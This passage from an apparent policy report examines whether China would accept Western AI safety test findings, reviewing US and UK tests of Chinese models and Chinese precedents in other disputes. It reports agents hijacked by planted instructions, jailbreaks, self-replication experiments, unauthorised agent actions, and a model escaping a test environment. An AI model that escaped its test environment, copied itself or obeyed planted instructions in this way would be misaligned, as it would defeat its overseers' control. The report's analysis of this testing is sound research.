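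The biosecurity statement and the London declaration both concern threats from third parties, such as terrorists and criminals. The two sides can agree on these threats without either admitting that its own companies are the source of the danger. With loss of control, however, the source is the developer, which has usually broken no law and may be a company that its government wants to protect. Progress on biosecurity is therefore weak evidence that Americans and Chinese could agree to stop a training run.

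Some unofficial talks have come closer to the subject. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and groups from Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants could not attribute remarks, which probably helped them speak freely, but outsiders have no record of who agreed to what.

Tsinghua scholars have been more open about what they want from the two governments. Just before the Washington summit in September 2026, Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks China and the US share. He wanted agreed rules for reporting incidents and regular meetings between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted a crisis channel with clear conditions for using it, as reported in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Under either proposal,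 China would receive an American warning in an agreed form and could decide for itself how to respond.

American experts had similarly modest expectations at a Brookings Institution event in October. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without committing either side to restraint. His examples included how to evaluate loss of control and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable model at this stage because the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data such negotiations need.

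At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings emphasised official dialogue because it brings "buy-in from Beijing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Unofficial talks can work out what a notification should contain or how to run a test, but only the government can permit Chinese institutions to act on the results.

### From the scientists to the state

One reason to treat the scientists as a guide to Chinese policy is their access to officials, which goes beyond Xue's advisory role at the State Council. According to IDAIS, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing meeting, and the officials were enthusiastic. They met officials again after the Shanghai meeting. That month, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official summaries of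 Hinton's meetings with Chen and with a vice minister of science mention safety but not the specific dangers discussed.

Concern about loss of control extends beyond the signatories of these statements. Zheng Nanning, a senior engineer who is not on the IDAIS lists, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned the Shanghai AI conference that AI that controls its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

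Chinese officials sometimes use language similar to the scientists'. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official passages about AI that improves itself, AI that deceives people and the need for a "stop button". MIRI is an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to look for encouraging passages. Its sources include a July 2023 speech by China's ambassador to the UN, given three months before the first dialogue, so the scientists' joint statements cannot be the source of all the passages.

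CnAISDA's Paris proposal is a closer match. Its passage on curbing dangerous models is almost the same as one in the Beijing statement, and its English version includes the Venice statement's early-warning thresholds. But the groups behind the proposal and the statements overlap so much that the similarities could just be the same people repeating themselves.

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is better evidence of the scientists' influence. According to Concordia AI, the plan calls for shared platforms for "mutually recognized AI safety testing". It came ten months after the Venice signatories asked for mutual recognition of safety frameworks. But mutual recognition is a common idea in trade policy, so officials may not have needed the scientists to suggest it. Concordia AI is also not neutral, since its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

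Events in 2024 offer a better test than comparing phrases. In Beijing in March, the scientists called for red lines, and the officials who heard the proposal reportedly liked it. Two months later in Seoul, China did not sign the ministers' statement on risk thresholds, but Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, signed the commitments for developers. In this one case, the chief executive's signature matched what the company did next, but not what the Chinese government did.

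The scientists' domestic proposals are another test of their influence, because China could have adopted them without anyone else's agreement. In Beijing the scientists asked for immediate registration of training runs above certain thresholds. More than two years later, China's published rules don't require a review before training ends, though the planned legislation may change this. So far the scientists have had more visible success in getting officials to talk about extreme risks than in getting rules against them.

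The Carnegie Endowment analysis describes experts who promoted AI safety and helped make it a respectable subject in China. It also finds that the leadership's immediate priority has been innovation for economic growth, so leaders may respect the scientists' concern and still put growth first.

The scientists also speak within political limits. A prominent Chinese academic would take a risk by publicly demanding that Beijing obey a Western body, so the absence of such a demand from the statements doesn't tell us what the signatories privately think. But the authorities evidently tolerate public warnings about dangerous AI, though they may not share the concern. Yao, Xue and their colleagues have signed texts about shutting down dangerous AI, and they have continued to advise the government and represent China abroad. In April 2026 Xue spoke about existential risk from AI at a public meeting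 that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in the US Capitol complex, and Xue's own institute publicised it in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026).

Self-selection is a more serious problem, because researchers who think loss of control is far-fetched had little reason to attend the dialogues. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the dialogues, so their repeated signatures are weak evidence of what other Chinese scientists think. Both also contributed to the International AI Safety Report and sit on the Singapore committee, so the documents are only partly independent evidence.

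None of this evidence comes from a survey, so it cannot show how common these views are among Chinese AI researchers or the Chinese public. A survey would help only if it asked specifically about acting on foreign tests. A Chinese researcher might believe that AI could escape human control and that countries should agree to pause it if the danger grows, but still oppose a pause based on foreign tests. Questions about AI risk in general, or about international rules, would not reveal that opposition. Respondents might also hesitate to say that China should defer to a foreign body, for the same political reasons as the signatories.

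A recent commentary gives a better idea of how a Chinese expert might treat a finding from a Network member. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cybersecurity tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. Nine days later, Dong (2026) cited the report in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* as evidence that increasingly capable systems are hard to keep under control.

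Dong, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thus used a British finding as evidence, which is the second degree of acceptance. The finding was easy to accept because it concerned American models and required no action from China. Even so, Dong wanted scientists from different countries to decide jointly what to test, what counts as evidence and how to check it.

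## How China and the West have treated each other's tests of AI models

Dong was citing a British test of American models. Western tests of Chinese models are harder for China to accept, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several since September 2025. These are the closest thing so far to a trial of whether China would accept findings from a Western-led network, but they are limited. None included a request that a company stop training, so China's response can show only whether it disputes or uses Western results, the two lowest degrees of acceptance.

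### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek, comparing three of the company's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the widest gaps were in security. One test measured hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. R1-0528 was the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, but agents running on it followed such instructions about 12 times as often as agents running on the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

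In the announcement of these results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also compared prices, counted downloads and measured how often each model repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it was required to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. A Chinese official could fairly read the evaluation as promotion for American models that included a security test.

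In February 2026, NIST stated that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Anyone in Beijing who wants to argue that the Network serves American interests can quote this statement.

CAISI's later publications are drier in tone. The most detailed is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

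| Chinese model | Tester and date of publication | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | NIST (CAISI), September 2025 | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software tasks; heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
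| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Resisted hijacking well; refused none of 10 tasks in building software attacks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Took full control of the target in 0 of 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the best models |

Some of these results are favorable to the Chinese developer, Z.ai. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests even under a jailbreak. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Under the theory of biased advisers, such findings should make CAISI's criticisms easier to believe, since an institute that only wanted to damage Z.ai would have little reason to publish favorable results.

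The "eight months" figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves, assuming that the odds of success depend only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies those odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

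Such a gap is mostly reassuring for safety purposes, though American officials present it as a victory. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, although Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If hacking ability were the ground for a halt, the American models would reach the limit first, so Beijing loses little by not disputing such a finding.

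### How Beijing and the developers responded

No official Chinese reply to the results of these evaluations is known. The closest statements concern bans and sanctions. In March 2025, six months before CAISI's first report, news emerged that US Commerce Department bureaus had barred DeepSeek from government devices. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to the "politicizing" of trade and technology (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*).

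China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) used much the same language in 2026, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. It accused the US government of stigmatising Chinese companies on "various fabricated grounds". According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, this was the Chinese government's first direct response to the charge that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

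The Chinese government attacked American motives when a penalty was possible, and apparently said nothing when CAISI published scores. That silence fits the lowest degree of acceptance, which is not disputing a finding, but it is weak evidence because nobody had asked China to do anything. The Hong Kong press did report the scores. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave Kimi K3's score of 32.2% on a test of building software attacks beside the American average of 76.2%.

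Two weeks before CAISI's report, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in *Nature* that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content. But they rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a much more favorable comparison than CAISI's.

Two other developers changed their practices within months of a critical test. CAISI published its results on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in mid-July 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its parameters for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. A researcher told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as its public reason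 for such a delay.

Moonshot went further in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it aimed not to publish parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In July the British and American testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

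Given the timing, both companies may have been acting on the foreign findings, but neither is known to have credited the foreign tests, and both had other reasons for their changes. Z.ai's announcement echoed the limited-access scheme that Anthropic had set up for its Mythos model. Four months before Z.ai delayed its open-weight release, Chinese scientists at the London dialogue had also recommended such delays. The Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI-driven hacking tools the week before Moonshot's announcement. The two cases do show that Chinese developers will accept some commercial cost over a danger that Western testers also measure, provided that they can present the decision as their own.

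The ability became publicly available despite Z.ai's delay. Japan's AI safety institute, a member of the Network, tested GLM-5.3 after the company had published the parameters. It found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Beijing might find it easier to discuss a Japanese finding than one from CAISI, but no Chinese reply to it has appeared either.

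### Chinese tests of Western models

Chinese researchers made a much more dramatic claim before CAISI had tested any DeepSeek models. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They set up two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to act as agents and instructed them to copy themselves. Llama produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. In a follow-up paper in March 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

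Western institutes do not seem to have answered the Fudan papers directly. Britain's institute published its own test of the same danger, RepliBench, in April 2025, with nearly the opposite result. RepliBench tests the steps a model would need to replicate in the outside world: getting money and computing power, copying its parameters out of a secured system, installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The five leading models tested managed many of the parts, but the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

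Both results can be true, because the Fudan models had access to their own files, which were undefended, whereas RepliBench tests whether a model could overcome obstacles. More data would not settle the disagreement, which is about what "self-replication" should mean.

The Fudan case also bears on an idea from the theory of expert communities, that a Chinese finding would influence Beijing when a foreign one would not. Scientists at the Beijing dialogue had named self-replication as a red line, and nine months later Chinese researchers declared that a Chinese company's model had crossed it. Alibaba went on publishing Qwen models, and no regulator is known to have intervened. Officials had a defensible reason not to act, because the red line forbids copying "without explicit human approval" and the Fudan team had told the models to copy themselves. But the episode shows that such a declaration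 achieves little unless people have agreed on the test in advance.

Chinese testers do not agree among themselves either. Fudan declared that models had crossed the red line on self-replication. Seven months later, in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk and placed none, Chinese or American, in the red zone. On self-replication, it rated most models green and certain reasoning models yellow, which it treats as an early warning.

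Western governments do not appear to have disputed the Shanghai results, which did not require them to do anything. Beijing has likewise been silent about CAISI's scores. So neither side has yet had to say whether it would trust the other's laboratory if an important decision depended on the findings.

### What each side counts as loss of control

Chinese and Western lists of warning signs have much in common. Both include self-replication and deception. The Shanghai laboratory tests for deception under the name "strategic deception and scheming". Western testers also look for the other behaviours that TC260's framework of September 2026 cites, such as disabling shutdown scripts and escaping from test environments. The Shanghai laboratory also lists AI that carries out AI research without human control, which leading American developers test for too.

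The shared warning signs can appear in a Chinese model. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a cyber-testing environment built by the British government, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches. The escape was a warning sign under the Chinese framework, so Chinese officials would have found it hard to call the category a Western invention. They could still have questioned whether the environment had simply been poorly secured.

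The lists match more closely than the published tests do. None of the five evaluations in the table above measures loss of control. CAISI tested whether people could misuse Chinese models, whether attackers could hijack them, how capable they were and, in two cases, how closely they followed the Party line. A model could do badly on all of these measures and still shut down when told to. Western testers therefore have almost no record of making the finding about Chinese models that a halt would require. China's planned national benchmark also omits loss of control.

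Each side also mixes its politics into its tests. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, questioned in Chinese, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, and counted this as censorship. Chen reports that the Chinese benchmark has headings for "content safety" and "value alignment", where the same answers might score well. A joint test of loss of control would have to leave out such questions, which should be possible because a model's resistance to shutdown is unrelated to what it says about the Party.

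### One model, several scores

Even friendly institutes get different results from the same model. In the Network's first joint exercise, in 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The U.S. Commerce Department said the exercise showed how small differences in method could affect the results.

A later exercise examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with institutes or government offices from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, and Australia contributed, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants tested two models, the French Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They found that safeguards varied by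 language and by type of harm. The AI models used as automated graders were also more reliable in some languages than in others when compared with human reviewers. No Chinese model or institute took part in either exercise, although Chinese testers could have helped with the Mandarin.

The recent American reports show how much test scores can depend on details. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. On ExploitBench, a public test of how well models can build software attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% in its report of 8 July. The joint assessment with the British institute on 23 July gave the same model 24%, and the testers did not explain the change. The difference hardly matters for a ranking, but under a hypothetical treaty limit of 23%, the model would have passed in the first report and failed in the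 second.

The choice of tests can matter more than the settings. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind American models, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. The gap was much wider on some other tests, such as PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private.

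CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions are good answers to a charge of sloppiness, but Chinese engineers still cannot rerun PortBench.

Network members agree in principle that others should be able to replicate a result, but according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they have not settled how much to share when details of a test might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. The problem would be acute for a halt determination, because testers would be least willing to publish the most alarming tests.

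The Network's agreed methods also do not fully cover loss of control. Its *Best Practice* document covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way (its "propensity") and the interpretation of results. Loss of control involves all three. The Network may add them later, but if it announced today that a model was escaping control, it would be relying on methods its members had not yet jointly standardised. A state that wanted to reject the finding could cite that gap without questioning anyone's honesty.

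### Who can test which model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission to test the model. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same, including a Chinese laboratory that doubts the result. The developer cannot watch the test, filter the answers or withdraw the model halfway through.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its parameters later that month. The British and American testers examined the model before the parameters were published. Because of how it was hosted, they could run only some of their tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. UK AISI planned to test the model more fully once the parameters were public.

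Outsiders testing a closed model see only what the developer's service returns, and the developer can refuse them access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, but the proposed treaty depends on testing models during training, before release. Chinese developers' habit of publishing model parameters has made the current exchange of findings possible, but it would not help outsiders test a model still in training. Beijing's new export controls, or its talks with companies about foreign access, may also lead these developers to publish less.

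Chinese testers also could not check CAISI's figures for American models, though they could check its figure for GLM-5.2. To measure the American models' full abilities, CAISI used versions with some safeguards turned off, which the public cannot get. The inability to check those figures might not matter for a halt determination about a Chinese model, which would depend on whether that model is dangerous and not on what its rivals can do. It would matter a great deal if the finding concerned an American model and Beijing had to stop its own companies because of it.

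The arrangement also makes the safety comparisons uneven. When CAISI tested refusals and resistance to hijacking, the American models had all their developers' protections switched on, including separate filters around the model. GLM-5.2 ran without any filters Z.ai adds to its own service, and CAISI warned that tests through that service might give different results. Testing GLM-5.2 this way is reasonable, because a criminal who downloads the model will not install the filters. But the tests compare American products with a Chinese model alone, so Z.ai could reasonably object if a reader took the results as a comparison of products.

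### Objecting to the method or to the motive

Chinese critics of a Western finding could raise technical objections about the prompts, private benchmarks, missing filters, and a score that changed within two weeks. The official statements raised none of these. Mao and the commerce ministry objected to what they took to be Washington's purpose, but they were responding to bans and accusations rather than to test results.

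More careful testing can address an objection to a test's method. If Z.ai said that CAISI had used the wrong prompt, for example, CAISI could rerun the test with another one, which might settle the dispute in a week. But a rerun would not remove a government's suspicion that the United States wants Chinese companies to fail.

A government can present one kind of objection as the other. A critic who is sincerely worried about method will usually name the setting that went wrong and say what result would be convincing. One who has already decided to reject the finding can point to a new flaw each time the testers fix one, and AI testing is so immature that critics will be able to find new flaws for a long time. Outsiders could tell the two apart more easily if both sides had agreed on the test before anyone saw the results.

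CAISI has a good scientific reason to keep the PortBench benchmark private, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. But because the benchmark is private, a Chinese laboratory can't check its score and has to trust an institute whose government describes Chinese models as belonging to an adversary.

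## How China has treated outside findings in other fields

China has not yet had to give anything up to accept a foreign test of an AI model. In other fields, it has faced outside findings that it stood to lose from accepting, and its responses are public. Five cases from the past decade concern maritime claims, radioactive water, the origin of a pandemic, an airliner and company audits. The useful questions about each case are who made the finding, what part China had in making it, what China stood to lose by accepting it, how China responded and what changed later.

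### The South China Sea award

China claims historic rights over most of the South China Sea, inside a boundary called the nine-dash line. In January 2013 the Philippines challenged these claims under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. Five arbitrators ruled unanimously in July 2016 that China's claim to historic rights within the line had no legal basis, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016). They also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, and that its island-building had severely damaged coral reefs.

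China chose not to take part in the arbitration. The Convention allowed it to name one of the five arbitrators, but it did not appoint even an agent to represent it, according to the court's case page, *The South China Sea Arbitration*. The arbitrators came from Ghana, France, Poland, the Netherlands and Germany. When one side stays away, the Convention requires a tribunal to satisfy itself that the other side's claim is well founded. The arbitrators therefore treated China's public statements as a formal objection, questioned the Philippines at two hearings and appointed their own technical experts, but China still rejected the award.

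To accept the ruling, China would have had to give up claims to fish, oil and gas across much of the sea. It would also have had to abandon its naval and air base on Mischief Reef or ask Manila for permission to stay.

China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2016), issued on the day of the award, called the award "null and void". The ministry argued that the dispute was really about territory, which the Convention does not cover, and that China had in 2006 excluded maritime boundaries from compulsory settlement. The arbitrators had already answered both points. They did not rule on who owned any land or draw any boundary, and the Convention lets a tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction.

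The tribunal read the Convention as making the award legally binding on China. Being legally bound is the highest degree of acceptance a treaty can provide, but China did not act on the finding, which is the next degree down. A state that has ratified a binding procedure can still argue that it never agreed to a particular use of it. China could make the same argument about a halt determination if the treaty left any doubt about which risks or models the institutes could judge.

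In 2019 China's conduct was in line with two of the 11 parts of the award checked by AMTI, a maritime research project at the Washington think tank CSIS. Some observers had hoped that China would quietly comply while rejecting the process, but even those two cases had other explanations. China had let Filipino fishermen return to the outer edge of Scarborough Shoal, apparently as a gesture to President Rodrigo Duterte, who had played down the award. It had also stopped building islands in the Spratlys, where it had run out of space for new landfill.

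China has not softened its position since. In July 2026, 14 governments commemorated the award's tenth anniversary in a joint statement (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea*, 2026). Five of the 14 belong to the Network in their own right. The Chinese ministry replied that the award was "a worthless piece of paper" (Newsgd, *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up*, 2026). *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (Gomez, 2026) reports that China still defies the award.

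### The Fukushima water report

The second case is closer to AI testing because a technical agency made a technical finding with help from a Chinese expert. In April 2021 Japan decided to release filtered water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant into the Pacific. It asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of which China is a member, to review the plan. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a "negligible" radiological impact on people and the environment.

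Outside experts from 11 countries, including China, served on the agency's task force. CGTN's *Expert regrets IAEA's 'hasty' report on radioactive Fukushima water release* (2023) identifies the Chinese member as Liu Senlin of the China Institute of Atomic Energy. He and the other outside experts advised in a personal capacity. The agency ran the task force and the conclusions were its own, so Liu's presence did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

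To accept the report, China would only have had to drop its objection to the release and go on buying Japanese seafood. Rejecting it also did China little harm, since Chinese buyers could find other suppliers, while Japan's fishing industry lost a major customer.

China objected to the IAEA's report on Japan's ocean discharge plan within hours of its release. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the IAEA's Releasing of a Comprehensive Report* (2023), the foreign ministry regretted the report's "hasty release" and said that not all the experts shared its conclusion. Wang (2023), in China Daily's *IAEA's report on Japan ocean discharge plan 'one-sided'*, says that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had admitted that the experts disagreed. China suspended imports of all Japanese aquatic products on 24 August, the day the discharge began, according to FAOLEX's *Announcement No. 103 of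 2023 of the General Administration of Customs* (2023).

In comments carried by CGTN, a state broadcaster, Liu complained that the agency had used the experts' input only for reference and had not consulted them enough before publishing. But he granted that Japan's current controls generally met the agency's standards, which was the main thing the report assessed. Most of his other criticisms concerned questions outside the review, such as how other ways of disposing of the water compared and whether the filters would work for decades.

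So the Chinese team member probably made the finding easier for Beijing to reject rather than accept, because the ministry could say that the team had disagreed. Beijing could reject an AI finding in the same way.

The ministry's first response had also demanded long-term international monitoring that would involve Japan's neighbours. China got this in September 2024. Under *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (2024), China could take its own samples and compare laboratory results with others, after which it would "begin to adjust" its ban on the basis of scientific evidence. The agreement did not require China to endorse the 2023 report. The two governments also disagreed on what to call the water, with China's text using "nuclear-contaminated water" and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs using "ALPS treated water", after the filtering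 system.

Grossi welcomed the agreement and said it built on sampling the IAEA was already doing. Experts from a Chinese laboratory joined sampling at sea the next month, according to Kyodo News' *IAEA to have marine sampling near Fukushima plant with China, others* (2024). China partly lifted the ban in June 2025. Its customs authority explained that the international monitoring and China's own tests had shown no abnormalities, according to Newsgd's *China conditionally resumes Japanese sea food imports*. Seafood from 10 of Japan's 47 prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo, remained banned (Fortune, 2025).

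China distrusted an outside finding, ran its own test, got a compatible result and changed its policy, which appears to fit the theory of verifiable evidence. But relations with Tokyo were also improving in 2025, and the samples may have given Beijing a respectable reason for a decision it already wanted to make.

Later events support the less flattering interpretation. In November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a conflict over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for Japan to use force. Days later China told Japan it was suspending seafood imports again. At *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 19, 2025* (2025), Mao said that Japan had not supplied technical materials it had promised. She added that, after Takaichi's remarks, there would be "no market" in China for Japanese seafood even if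 it got in. She did not mention any new radiation measurements.

The trade was still at a standstill in August 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *日媒：高市涉台答辩令日水产品对华出口继续受阻* (2026), which relays a Kyodo report, quotes a Japanese official as saying the root cause was political. Two years of joint sampling had given China a way to relax the ban but had not prevented an unrelated dispute from blocking the trade.

### The origin of COVID-19

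China played a much larger part in the first international study of where COVID-19 came from. The World Health Organization (WHO) agreed the terms of the study with Beijing in 2020. The team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, with a leader from each side. It worked in Wuhan in January and February 2021. Chinese institutions had collected most of the data before the international members arrived.

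The joint report appeared on 30 March 2021. The team rated it "likely to very likely" that the virus had reached people through an intermediate animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had come from a laboratory incident. It rated a third route, frozen food, as possible. Accepting these conclusions did China almost no harm, because the team blamed no Chinese institution and the frozen-food theory, which Chinese officials liked, allowed for a source abroad.

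China accepted the report, but others objected. On the day of publication, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the international experts had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed more investigation. The United States, Britain and 12 other governments issued a statement of concern about delays and missing data. That August, Peter Ben Embarek, who had led the international experts, told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to let the report discuss the laboratory theory only if it did not recommend any specific studies of that theory.

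In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. This time China had a lot to lose, because a bad result could have exposed it to blame for a pandemic that had killed millions. The US had added to the pressure in May, when President Biden gave intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. Six days after Tedros's proposal, a Chinese vice health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan and called it arrogant towards science. China wanted the search to move to other countries.

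The WHO then set up a new scientific advisory group, again with a Chinese member. In June 2025 the group reported that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not handed over information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories. In April 2025 the Chinese government had published a white paper in which it cited the 2021 joint study in its defence and urged investigators to look at the United States.

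Giving China half of the team therefore secured its acceptance of one report but not its cooperation with the next. It also made the first report less credible to other governments. If Chinese officials could keep awkward questions out of a joint AI assessment, Beijing might accept the result but Washington might not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is the field in which China has most clearly acted on a danger before the United States did. Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people. On 12 March the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the design.

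China had no role in either decision. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China, did send experts to an international panel that examined how the FAA had originally certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel reported in October 2019 and had no say over when the MAX would return to service.

The Chinese regulator grounded nearly 100 aircraft on 11 March, about a day after the second crash, rather than risk a crash in China by going along with the FAA's first judgement. It pointed out that both of the crashed aircraft had been nearly new and had gone down soon after take-off. It did not wait for the FAA, the manufacturer's home regulator, or for proof of the cause.

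China was much slower to accept that the 737 MAX was safe again. Chinese officials ran their own review, including a test flight in China in August 2021, and approved Boeing's changes on 2 December 2021, just over a year after the FAA and ten months after the EU's regulator. China was in a trade dispute with Washington throughout, so critics suspected that Beijing was using the aircraft as a bargaining chip. The delay alone is weak evidence of this, because India and Singapore had cleared the MAX only in August and September 2021.

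Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, and Boeing did not deliver new ones to China until a year after that. By April 2025 the MAX's safety was no longer in dispute, but Chinese customers stopped taking any Boeing aircraft that month during a tariff fight between the United States and China. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the tariffs, and deliveries resumed after the two governments reached a truce.

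### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

In the fifth case, China gave way to a demand for audit inspections. US law requires a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors of every company listed on an American stock exchange. For more than a decade China refused to let the board's inspectors work freely in the mainland and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and the protection of state secrets. In December 2021 the board formally determined that it could not inspect audit firms in either place.

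China has no seat on the board and took no part in that determination, but the finding carried a penalty. Under a law Congress passed in 2020, companies would lose their American listings if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. To protect those listings, Beijing would have to let a foreign government's inspectors read files that might contain sensitive information about Chinese companies and their customers.

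The United States and China signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The US audit board said its inspectors could choose any audit, see complete papers and interview anyone involved. China's securities regulator said the Americans would obtain documents through the Chinese authorities and hold interviews with Chinese officials taking part. Both descriptions could be accurate, and each side could claim to have protected what mattered to it. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had received full access.

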